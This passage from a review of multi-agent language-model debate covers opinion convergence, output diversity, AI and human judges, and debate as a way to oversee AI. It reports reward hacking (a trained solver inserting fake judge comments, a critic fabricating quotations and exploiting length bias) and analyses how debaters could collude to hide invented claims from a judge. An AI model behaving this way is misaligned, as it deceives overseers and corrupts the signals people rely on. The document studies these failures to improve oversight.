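| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Qian's debates and the subsidy debates both used GPT-5.6 Sol, so its results can be roughly compared. When it defended its own opinions in Qian's debates, it changed its option in 5.5% of comparisons with two agents and 1.5% with three. In the subsidy debates, 10% of its agents left their assigned side, and discussion doubled the average change in their scores. This fits the idea that assigned views are less stable than a model's own, but the subsidy debates were also longer and measured opinions differently.

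Repeated questioning can erode a weaker assignment even without discussion. When Claude Opus 5 agents had less committed personas, the standard deviation of their scores fell from 0.47 to 0.14 over 20 rounds in which they read nothing from their peers. With discussion it fell to 0.16, so the peers made almost no difference in this case.

GPT-4.1 fits the idea less well. Its agents stayed on their sides in the subsidy debates, and those in favour became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91 on average. But GPT-4.1 agents converged in Wan and colleagues' debates. The prompts may explain the difference. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave each agent a fixed persona for the whole discussion, whereas Wan and colleagues stated the stance only in the first prompt and later told the agents they could change their view.

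It is also unclear whether the agents that moved were returning to their model's own opinion. Of the Claude Opus 5 agents, 40% no longer held their assigned side but only 20% crossed to the opposite one. The other 20% apparently ended exactly in the middle and may have been compromising with their peers. None of the three experiments compared assigned and self-chosen views within the same debate, which would test this directly. A designer who needs a stance to last should therefore first check whether the chosen model holds assigned stances under discussion, then repeat the stance in every prompt.

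### Better texts, but less varied ones

In creative work, agents' output can become less varied even when no agent changes its opinion. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* tested five agents on four tasks: proposing research ideas, writing argumentative essays, solving practical problems with household objects, and general creative writing. The agents debated for two rounds, and then a judge running on the same model chose the best text. The researchers used the same calculation as Yang and colleagues' $K^*$ to score the variety of the results from five separate sessions, so the highest possible score is 5.

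These are the results for Qwen3-8B on two of the tasks, with quality out of 100:

| Method | Quality, research ideas | Variety, research ideas | Quality, essays | Variety, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.5 | 2.54 | 73.7 | 1.52 |
| Best of five separate answers | 67.2 | 2.58 | 74.2 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary debate | 74.0 | 2.47 | 80.6 | 1.47 |
| Debate with assigned professions | 72.2 | 2.58 | 82.3 | 1.67 |
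| Debate designed for variety | 71.5 | 3.04 | 82.8 | 2.24 |

Debate improved the texts considerably, though part of the gain may come from extra attempts, since debate produced 15 texts for every five in the comparison without discussion. Variety fell slightly with Qwen and somewhat more with Gemma 3 12B, whose variety score for research ideas dropped from 2.69 for single answers to 2.44 after debate. Longer debates raised quality and reduced variety further. After five rounds, Qwen's research ideas scored 78.0 for quality and 2.38 for variety.

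The researchers argue that separate sessions can differ only if the agents within each session remain different. Their mathematical proof assumes that agents who come to resemble one another will also resemble the agents in other sessions, but this need not happen. Suppose all five agents in each session copy one of that session's first drafts, chosen at random. Each session then ends with five identical texts, but the sessions differ from one another as much as independent drafts do. In the researchers' experiments, variety within sessions and variety between sessions did fall together, so preserving differences within a session may still be useful, even though the proof doesn't show that it is necessary.

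### A different model for each value

Using different models can also reduce agreement on policy questions. *Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) tested this with a system called the AI Council. Three agents each argue for one policy option over three rounds. Seven evaluators then read the debate and rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Each evaluator ranks by an assigned value, such as safety, practicality or simplicity. Sela first ran every agent on Mistral-7B, then gave each evaluator a different small model.

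Sela's measure of agreement starts from $m$, the number of evaluators who put the most popular option first. An even split among the three options counts as 0% and unanimity as 100%:

$$C = \frac{m - 7/3}{7 - 7/3}.$$

If five of the seven evaluators choose the same option, $C$ is 57%, which is lower than their 71% share of the votes. On a question about child welfare, using different models lowered the average $C$ from 70.9% to 46.1%, equivalent to a fall from about 5.6 votes for the most popular option to 4.5. On a question about housing, $C$ fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, or from about 4.5 votes to 3.4.

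Using different models instead of a single one had little effect on which child welfare policy won. One option offered families intensive support from staff with small caseloads, which made it attractive from almost any perspective. It won all 25 runs with a single model and 32 of 35 with different models. The housing options were more evenly matched. With a single model, public housing won 23 of 25 runs. With different models, rent control won 15 of 35 runs, public housing won 12, looser building rules won 3, and 5 ended in a tie.

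Sela tried only Mistral-7B as the single model. If another model used alone would have produced less agreement, mixing models explains less of the added disagreement. Some of that disagreement also came from agents that did not follow their assigned value. Three evaluators had to judge by safety, but one of them often argued from performance instead. Claude Sonnet 4 rated how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its value. Among the pairs of values that Sela expected to conflict, both agents argued faithfully from their values in only 55% of cases on child welfare and 45% on housing. A wider spread of votes can therefore overstate how well the council represents different values.

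Giving more weight to the faithful evaluators did not solve the problem. It lowered agreement on child welfare from 46.1% to 40.8% but raised it on housing from 22.9% to 26.6%. The evaluators with the highest ratings on housing mostly preferred looser building rules, so the weighting strengthened that position and weakened the others.

### Starting with more positions

One way to preserve a range of views is to start the debate with more of them. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample more first answers than the debate needs, then choose a set with as many distinct answers as possible.

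Suppose a model takes an unusual position in 10% of its answers. The position will appear at least once in five samples 41% of the time, and in 20 samples 88% of the time. If the 20 samples contain no more than five different positions, the program can start a five-agent debate with at least one agent for each. This more than doubles the chance that the debate includes the unusual position, but it requires 15 extra answers.

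The selection also hides how common each position was. If 16 of the 20 answers agreed, only one agent in five might represent them after the selection. On a question with a right answer, this can discard a correct majority. Zhu and colleagues prove that their selection does at least as well as random sampling, but they assume that starting with more distinct answers never makes a debate less likely to succeed, which could be false in a case like this one. They still report better results than ordinary debate and voting on six sets of reasoning questions, using this selection and a second method that trains agents to state and use their confidence.

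Losing the majority matters less for an open question, as long as nobody presents the final tally as a measure of support. But someone still has to decide which answers count as distinct. This is simple for yes-or-no verdicts but harder for street plans, because two plans might differ only in the position of a parking bay, which matters a great deal to some residents.

### Reading the peers who differ most

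The creative debate designed for variety uses two methods to keep the agents from converging. Every prompt repeats the agent's cognitive lens, such as logical analysis, emotional reasoning or analogy. Each agent also reads only the two peers whose latest texts differ most in meaning from its own. Estornell and Liu had earlier used a similar filter to keep agents from following a mistaken majority.

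Choosing distant peers made the research ideas more varied, as well as giving each agent less to read. With two peers per agent, variety was 2.75 when the program chose the most similar peers, 2.88 when it chose at random and 3.04 when it chose the most different. Quality stayed between 72.1 and 72.8. In a small comparison by human readers, the full method gave the more varied set of texts for 35 of 40 prompts. The readers preferred its texts nine times and those of ordinary debate ten times, and called the other 21 comparisons ties.

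The method also saves computation. For research ideas, agents read 15,631 tokens per prompt instead of 22,359, while the amount they wrote hardly changed. The effect on quality depended on the task and the model. Qwen's research ideas scored 2.5 points lower than in ordinary debate, but its essays scored 2.2 points higher.

Averages hide some useless answers, however. One group, asked how to carry a lamp home with a backpack, socks, a T-shirt and bubble wrap, discussed whether the lamp was "too big" or "too valuable" and never explained how to carry it. Another, asked for a haiku, wrote a short essay about haiku. An unusual way of thinking can lead an agent away from the task, so designers using this method need to check that the answers still meet the practical requirements.

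In another version of the subsidy debates, agents named the peers they took seriously and then read only those. The GPT-4.1 agents, which had the less committed personas here, mostly chose like-minded peers. Their scores ended with a standard deviation of 0.44, compared with 0.34 when everyone read everyone. This preserved disagreement by keeping the two sides apart, so neither had to answer the other's objections. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents did not favour like-minded peers, and their scores ended close together whether they chose whom to read or read everyone.

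Reading fewer peers does not protect facts. On the moral dilemmas, GPT-4.1 agents in a chain retained fewer critical facts than agents that all read one another. Mixing models may not help much either, although Wan and colleagues suggest that it can slow the loss. On news stories, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents retained 59.8% of the critical facts, only slightly more than the average of about 56% for separate groups of each model. A group of only Qwen agents retained 71.5%.

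### Cooperation, stubbornness and isolation

Qian's friendly and hostile prompts suggest that telling agents to cooperate rather than compete mainly affects their tone. The friendly prompt encouraged agents to look for common ground, which can make a group sound united even if its members still hold different positions. The hostile prompt produced more objections but few changed answers. Both used the same number of turns, and Qian did not measure whether either improved the arguments or brought out more facts.

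Wan and colleagues told some agents to be receptive to their peers and others to be stubborn. The stubborn agents kept a much wider range of stances, but neither instruction reliably preserved more facts. An agent can keep its stance and still lose the facts that support it.

All these instructions concern how readily an agent should agree. A more cooperative task would be to build a complete list of facts before taking sides. Wan and colleagues propose a similar shared record of evidence, which the agents would maintain throughout the discussion, but have not tested it. Such a list would take up space in every prompt, and a false claim could remain in it as easily as a true one.

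Small models may do better if they judge the arguments separately. Before settling on isolated evaluators, Sela tried showing them summaries of one another's critiques. Many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that no evaluator had originally supported. Showing them only the critique from an opposing value still made them change too readily. When Sela asked them to reread their own reasoning, none of them changed a vote in ten runs. The models therefore gained little from the exchange. Keeping them apart avoids the problem and saves tokens, but an evaluator then cannot correct a mistake that another has noticed.

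### Publishing the disagreement

The simplest way to keep a minority position is to publish it beside the conclusion. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the first posts together contained nearly every critical fact. If a program saved those posts, the agents could debate for three rounds and the reader would still have all of this information. Storing the posts takes no extra model calls, and the agents don't have to read them again.

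The report could recommend closing the main street and also include the resident agent's original objection, the distance to the pharmacy and the condition that later changed its vote. A council member could then judge whether the permit bays answer the objection.

Someone still has to read the extra material. A model could summarise it with one more call, but it might drop the same details that disappeared during the discussion. Linking each point in the summary to the original post would let readers recover those details.

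For votes, Sela similarly recommends publishing the result with and without the weights for faithful reasoning. On housing, adding the weights changed the winner under the ranking score in 19 of 35 runs. A council that saw only one result would not know that its recommendation depended on how heavily the system weighted each agent.

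## Does setting agents against each other help a judge?

The judge in a judged debate usually knows less than the debaters, so the format helps only if competition between them favours the truth.

### Why honesty might win

Judged debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues give the example of a photograph that only the debaters can see. One debater truthfully says it shows a cat and points out the cat's green eye. The other claims it shows a dog on a lawn, so it must explain the green spot as a blade of grass. The first replies that a blade of grass would also be green just above or below that spot. Each lie forces the liar to invent another detail, which the honest debater can compare with the photograph. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it to the judge.

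A second example shows why a debate can stay short even when the full answer would take far too long to check. Suppose a debater gives a count of the prime numbers below one million. The judge can't count them all but can test a single number. The debater must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in two, and so on. After about 20 steps, they are arguing about whether one particular number is prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and test that number.

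Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this for perfect debaters. A judge with limited time who only checks finished solutions can settle the problems in a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. If lies always lose, training agents to win should also train them to be honest. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* points out that the original rules strengthen this incentive by instructing judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie.

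The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits gave the idea some support. The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to name its false answer at the start. If the liar could change its answer during the debate, the judge's accuracy was only 74.4%. The debaters also couldn't lie about the pixels, which made the judge's task easier than it would be in most real debates.

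### Tangled arguments and biased judges

In the prime number example, the opponent always knows which half is false. In other debates, it may know that a conclusion is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Suppose a debater presents an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. An opponent with time to check ten steps will find the mistake 1% of the time. In the other 99%, the judge sees an argument that nobody has refuted and may accept it for that reason. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a modified format in 2025 to reduce it, but it is still unclear how often such arguments would cause trouble in practice.

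Arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence cause a different problem. Under the original rules, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's points. This works for a proof, where one false step ruins the conclusion, but the case for closing the main street might rest on ten modest reasons and still be sound if one failed. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

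Judges can also make systematic mistakes. People tend to accept an argument more easily when they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. A vote among several judges won't remove a bias that most of them share. If the judge's verdict is the debaters' reward in training, the debaters will learn to exploit the judge's biases, a problem known as judge hacking.

### Debates before human judges

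Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The consultant usually has to defend the wrong answer in half the cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with such a consultant than with two debaters. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

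In 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters quote from a text that the judge could not read, and found that debate helped both human and AI judges. In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that when an AI judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate's early successes may therefore have come largely from debaters passing on evidence the judge could not see.

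Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In the consultancies, one copy argued for a side picked at random. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments over 448 sessions of each kind:

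| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Consensus view | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptics | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Debate helped sceptics about as much as it helped people who held the consensus view. Its advantage over consultancy came mainly from the consensus group, whom consultants talked out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Among sceptics, the difference between the two formats could be due to chance.

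Debate's lead also depends on how often the consultant is wrong, so a second debater is most useful to people who have little reason to trust the first. The counts that Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges reached the right answer about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for it and 37% when it argued against it. At those rates, consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had argued for the right answer in 70% of sessions instead of about half.

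*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, used less familiar topics. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each of the 507 participants judged only one debate or consultancy. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

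Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The debate group had started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so about half of its improvement could have come from people merely losing confidence in false beliefs. That can't explain the improvement in another group, which started at 52.0% and reached 63.0% after reading a debate. But this second gain was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

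Judges also did better when the researchers combined their verdicts. With a vote weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. As with debating agents, voting worked at least as well as discussion and took less effort.

### Debates before AI judges

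The same debates did much less for AI judges. These are the percentages of correct answers for models that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The title's contrast between people and weaker models partly reflects differences in prior knowledge. The facts were probably in most of the models' training data, so a debate could add little, whereas it gave the human judges new information. The researchers offer this explanation, which would also account for the success of AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, because those judges could not have known the answer in advance.

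The researchers told some models to hold a false general belief so that, as judges, they would have something to learn. Debate corrected few of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the prompt told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a judge that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues got a much better result when they gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and opinions of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

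Panels of identical AI judges had the same trouble as panels of identical debaters. In the October study, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them given false beliefs, discussed each debate as a panel. When they had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When they didn't have to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, these figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, so lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

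### One good critic

The usual consultancy makes debate look good by forcing the consultant to lie half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this advantage. In their experiments, a strong model proposes its own solution and argues for it. In the debate condition, the same model also plays a critic, which may agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles with coloured grids, and compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models:

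| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first pair has a range because its result depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. The last two results are small enough to be due to chance.

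The gains are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions. In a discussion of the study under *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader warned that this score can rise even if a judge is only guessing. Suppose half the solutions are correct. A judge that approves 90% of them at random scores about 40, and one that approves 50% at random scores 50. A critic could therefore add ten points just by making the judge approve less often. But a judge that only became stricter would also reject more correct solutions. For the three pairs that improved, debate reduced the approval of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points while the rejection of correct ones stayed about the same, so the judges had become better at telling the two apart.

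Elasky and colleagues found that in all the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but only 31% after a debate, so the presence of a critic seems to have made it less careful. Because there were only five pairs of models, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable, these conditions can't be separated from general ability.

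Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Without the later rounds, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. A second consultant did not help in the same way as a critic, so the gain on the programming problems didn't come from extra text alone. For a user who wants to check one answer, an independent critique may be as good as a full debate and takes less compute.

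The same reader objected that a critic who is free to agree is not really an adversary, and the researchers accepted this. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use honest criticism from a stronger model, but it does not test whether the judge can resist a debater trying to deceive it.

### Training agents to win

Unlike a fixed debater, a debater in training can learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) examined this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), one model writes solutions, another grades them, and training makes the kinds of solution that get high grades more common. The model writing the solutions may learn to raise its grades without getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking.

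The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and did not see the correct answers. In the debate version, the model being trained also learned to critique its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, whether or not the solution was correct.

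Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its grades rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed close to that level. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

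The stability matters more than the two extra points. People would use an AI judge mainly for tasks that have no answer key, where they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

However, the critic did not become honest and learned to object to nearly everything, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because only objections earned a reward. Some of its objections were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer messages and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

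They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under 50 words. With this judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues had found replies useless, but their critics were not being trained and so were not rewarded for bluffing. A reply may be worth including when the critic has been trained to win and the judge can't check its claims.

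These results support only part of the original argument. Facing a critic kept the solver accurate, but the critic often argued dishonestly. The results also come from maths problems, which have definite answers. On a question like whether to close the main street, a judge would find it harder to tell a valid objection from a quibble.

### Should the debaters choose their sides?

When a question has one right answer, assigning sides forces one debater to defend a false answer. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their own sides so that training would not explicitly reward a debater for deceiving the judge.

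Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) compared the two arrangements in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They used moral and other subjective questions, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who badly needs to pass. They first asked four models each question several times and in different words. They kept 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as each model's beliefs.

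Before some of the debates, a model chose which side to defend. The model often switched to the judge's side when the prompt described a judge who was likely to disagree with its belief, but rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. A freely chosen side is therefore weak evidence of what a model believes if the model knows who will judge it. If both debaters adapt to the judge, they may also choose the same answer, and neither will challenge the judge's existing view.

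All four models won more often when they defended their own beliefs than when they argued against them. But when another model compared individual arguments without being told who wrote them, it preferred the ones that went against the writer's beliefs, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples.

The apparent contradiction between the two findings may come partly from the judges' different preferences, since Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates and GPT-5-chat rated the single arguments. The debate judge also picked the same answer to a question in about 85% of repeated trials, regardless of who defended it. If it shared the debaters' beliefs, which is likely for models with similar training, the debaters may have won because the judge already agreed with them, not because they argued better for what they believed.

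An agent assigned a viewpoint may make the clearer and better-documented case for a position it would otherwise reject. The quality of a single argument is therefore a poor guide for a judge who hears both sides. It matters more whether a claim survives the other side's reply and whether the judge can check it.

Debaters are more persuasive when they believe what they argue, but this helps the judge only if their beliefs are usually right. Suppose that two copies of one model both wrongly believe that closing the street would slow the buses down. The copy assigned to argue that the buses would run faster is right but doesn't believe its own case, so the copy defending the false answer has the advantage. Two different models are more likely to disagree sincerely, in which case the judge hears each answer from a debater that believes it.

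Speaking order also matters. When the debaters took turns, Carro and colleagues found that the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Most later experiments avoid this by having both sides write at the same time. A designer can also run each debate twice, reversing the order the second time, and distrust any verdict that changes.

### When winning pays too well

Competition encourages a debater to reveal facts that help its own side. If the agent arguing "no" knows that the pharmacy is 400 metres from the nearest permit bay, it will say so. But some facts are useful only when combined with facts the other side has. Suppose the "yes" agent knows that a lane behind the shops is empty before ten, and the "no" agent knows that the suppliers could deliver earlier. Together, these facts solve the delivery problem, but the "no" agent has little reason to mention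 the suppliers because this would help its opponent.

Young models this conflict as a game in which each agent can either contribute what it knows to a joint answer or argue only for its own side. Both agents care about the quality of the answer, but each receives a bonus for arguing only for its own side. Suppose the answer is worth 10 if both contribute and 6 if both argue only for their own sides. If only one contributes, what the two agents say doesn't fit together, and the answer is worth 2. The second agent sees the first agent's choice before making its own.

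If the bonus is 3 and the first agent contributes, the second gets 10 by contributing too and $2 + 3 = 5$ by refusing, so it contributes. If the first agent refuses, the second also refuses, because it gets $6 + 3 = 9$ by refusing and only 2 by contributing. The first agent therefore expects 10 from contributing and 9 from refusing, so both contribute and the answer is worth 10.

If the bonus is 5, the second agent would still return the favour, since 10 is better than $2 + 5 = 7$. But the first agent can now get $6 + 5 = 11$ by refusing, so it never makes the offer. Both argue only for their own sides, and the answer is worth 6. The change comes when the bonus exceeds 4, which is the difference between the joint answer and the safe one:

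$$\lambda^* = R - P = 10 - 6 = 4.$$

Here $R$ is the value of the joint answer, $P$ is the value when both agents play it safe, and $\lambda^*$ is the largest bonus that still allows cooperation. If the bonus exceeds $10 - 2 = 8$, the second agent would refuse to contribute even if the first did.

It takes a larger bonus to stop agents from combining their knowledge when they have more to gain from doing so. If the joint answer were worth only 7, a bonus slightly over 1 would be enough. A debate between agents that know much the same things could therefore lose the little they could add to each other's answers.

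In the game, agents receive a bonus for arguing only for their own side, even if they lose. Nobody has measured such a bonus in a real debate, and the game simplifies a lot. In the strictly competitive game that Irving and colleagues proposed, agents get no reward for the quality of a joint answer. That suits a judge who has to choose between two finished answers, but it works poorly for a council that hopes the debaters will find a better plan than either of them started with.

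A designer can also remove the bonus. In a cooperative procedure that researchers tested in 2026, the agents use human mediators' methods. They identify exactly where they disagree and examine the evidence for each conflicting claim. They then either agree or tell the judge which question they could not settle. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate.

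In the main street example, mediation would give the "no" agent a reason to mention the suppliers, and the council might learn that the only remaining dispute is over the distance to the pharmacy. But the method relies on the agents reporting their disagreements honestly. If both agents share a false belief or cooperate against the judge, the judge receives a unanimous answer. A separate critic could reduce this risk by checking the agreed answer once, since a single critique gave most of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. The critic should run on a different model, or it may miss the same mistake.

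## Can the debaters collude?

A judge can learn from two debaters only if they don't work together against the judge. Agents collude when some of them coordinate toward a goal that conflicts with the system's assigned goal. Suppose that in the debate about closing the main street, the "yes" agent invents a survey of shoppers and the "no" agent invents a figure for lost sales. If each notices the other's invention and neither mentions it, the judge sees them disagree but doesn't learn that both claims are false.

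Debaters can coordinate without colluding, for example by agreeing to skip an irrelevant point to save the judge time. A reader commenting on *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that people use "collusion" for cooperation that society disapproves of, usually because it harms a third party. In a judged debate, the third party is the judge or anyone who relies on the verdict.

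### Three explanations for the same silence

The two agents may have exchanged messages and agreed to stay silent. They may also have coordinated without any messages, each staying silent because it expected the other to do the same. Economists call this tacit collusion. For example, companies can keep prices high without discussing them if each expects that a price cut would start a price war.

The agents may also not have coordinated at all. Two copies of a model that can't recognise an invented survey will both leave it unchallenged, just as models with correlated errors pick the same wrong answer. The transcript looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Reading the agents' private messages can expose an agreement, but it won't reveal tacit collusion or a shared blind spot. Replacing one debater with a different model may remove the blind spot, but two different models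 can still agree to collude.

### Why a single zero-sum debate leaves no room for a deal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, one side's gain is the other's loss. Let a win count as 1 and a loss as −1. If both agents stay silent about the inventions, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 0. If both speak up, their chances are even again. If only one speaks up, it wins. The table gives the "yes" agent's expected score first:

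| | "No" agent stays silent | "No" agent speaks up |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" agent stays silent | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| "Yes" agent speaks up | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The two agents' scores always add up to zero, so a deal that gives one agent more than it could get by competing gives the other less, and the other has no reason to accept. If both agents agree not to expose each other, they score no better than if both did, and either can win by breaking the agreement.

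Zero-sum scoring removes the incentive to make deals, but it doesn't make debaters reveal everything. If both cases rest on the same doubtful traffic forecast, neither debater gains by exposing it, because that weakens both cases equally. Neither may mention the doubts, even without colluding.

### Rewards that both sides can share

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but noted that nobody has an independent measure of honesty, so the agents could tell lies that fit together and both collect the reward. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also warns that when rewards are not zero-sum, debaters have reasons to collaborate, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

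Suppose each agent in the main street example receives a bonus $b$ if the judge finds no false claim in the debate. Mutual silence is then worth $b$ to each agent instead of 0. With a bonus of 0.5, both agents prefer mutual silence to mutual exposure, but either can still get 1 by speaking up alone, so a deal to stay silent would be tempting but unstable. With a bonus above 1, neither agent would gain by breaking the silence.

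*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) nevertheless recommends a shared reward. In its collaborative format, both debaters receive more reward the more their messages reduce uncertainty about the correct answer, so each has a reason to supply missing evidence and point out weaknesses on both sides. They gain nothing by lying together, but calculating the reward requires knowing the correct answer. Without it, a designer would have to reward something else, such as the judge's confidence, which two debaters can raise by agreeing on something false.

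Irving and colleagues also describe a more extreme way for both sides to gain. An agent that broke into the program running the debate could make both debaters win every time. Its opponent could win an ordinary debate by reporting the attempt, but once the attempt has succeeded, the opponent has no reason to report it.

### Debates that repeat

An agent that will meet the same opponent again has to consider how the opponent will react. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to each debate relative to the one before it. Suppose both agents stay silent until one of them speaks up, and from then on both speak up in every debate. Staying silent is worth $b + \delta b + \delta^2 b + \dots = b/(1-\delta)$. Breaking the silence is worth 1 now and 0 in every later debate. Silence therefore pays if

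$$\frac{b}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \ge 1-b.$$

With a bonus of 0.5, the agents can stay silent in debate after debate if each gives the next debate at least half the weight of the current one. With no bonus, no weight below 1 is enough. Repeating a zero-sum debate doesn't create a reason to collude, but it makes collusion more stable if the agents already have something to gain together.

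Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies it to language models that set prices for competing firms, with prompts that tell each agent to maximise its profits over a shorter or longer period. In the paper's model, differences between agents undermine tacit collusion in two ways. A less patient agent has more reason to break the arrangement. In the debate example, with a bonus of 0.5, an agent with $\delta = 0.3$ would speak up even if its opponent had $\delta = 0.9$. And an agent that sees less of the market data can't reliably tell when the other has broken the arrangement, so it can't credibly threaten to retaliate.

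A designer can prevent retaliation by starting each question with agents that have no memory of earlier debates. Collusion is harder to prevent during training, because thousands of debates shape the same weights, and agents could learn not to challenge their opponents even without remembering those debates.

### Goals outside the debate

Debaters may have a reason to collude even if the designer doesn't reward them for it. Both might care about something besides winning, such as whether the council will rely on AI advice in future. If exposing made-up claims would make the council less willing to rely on it, each debater has a reason not to expose the other's.

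Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write an agent's total objective as

$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi,$$

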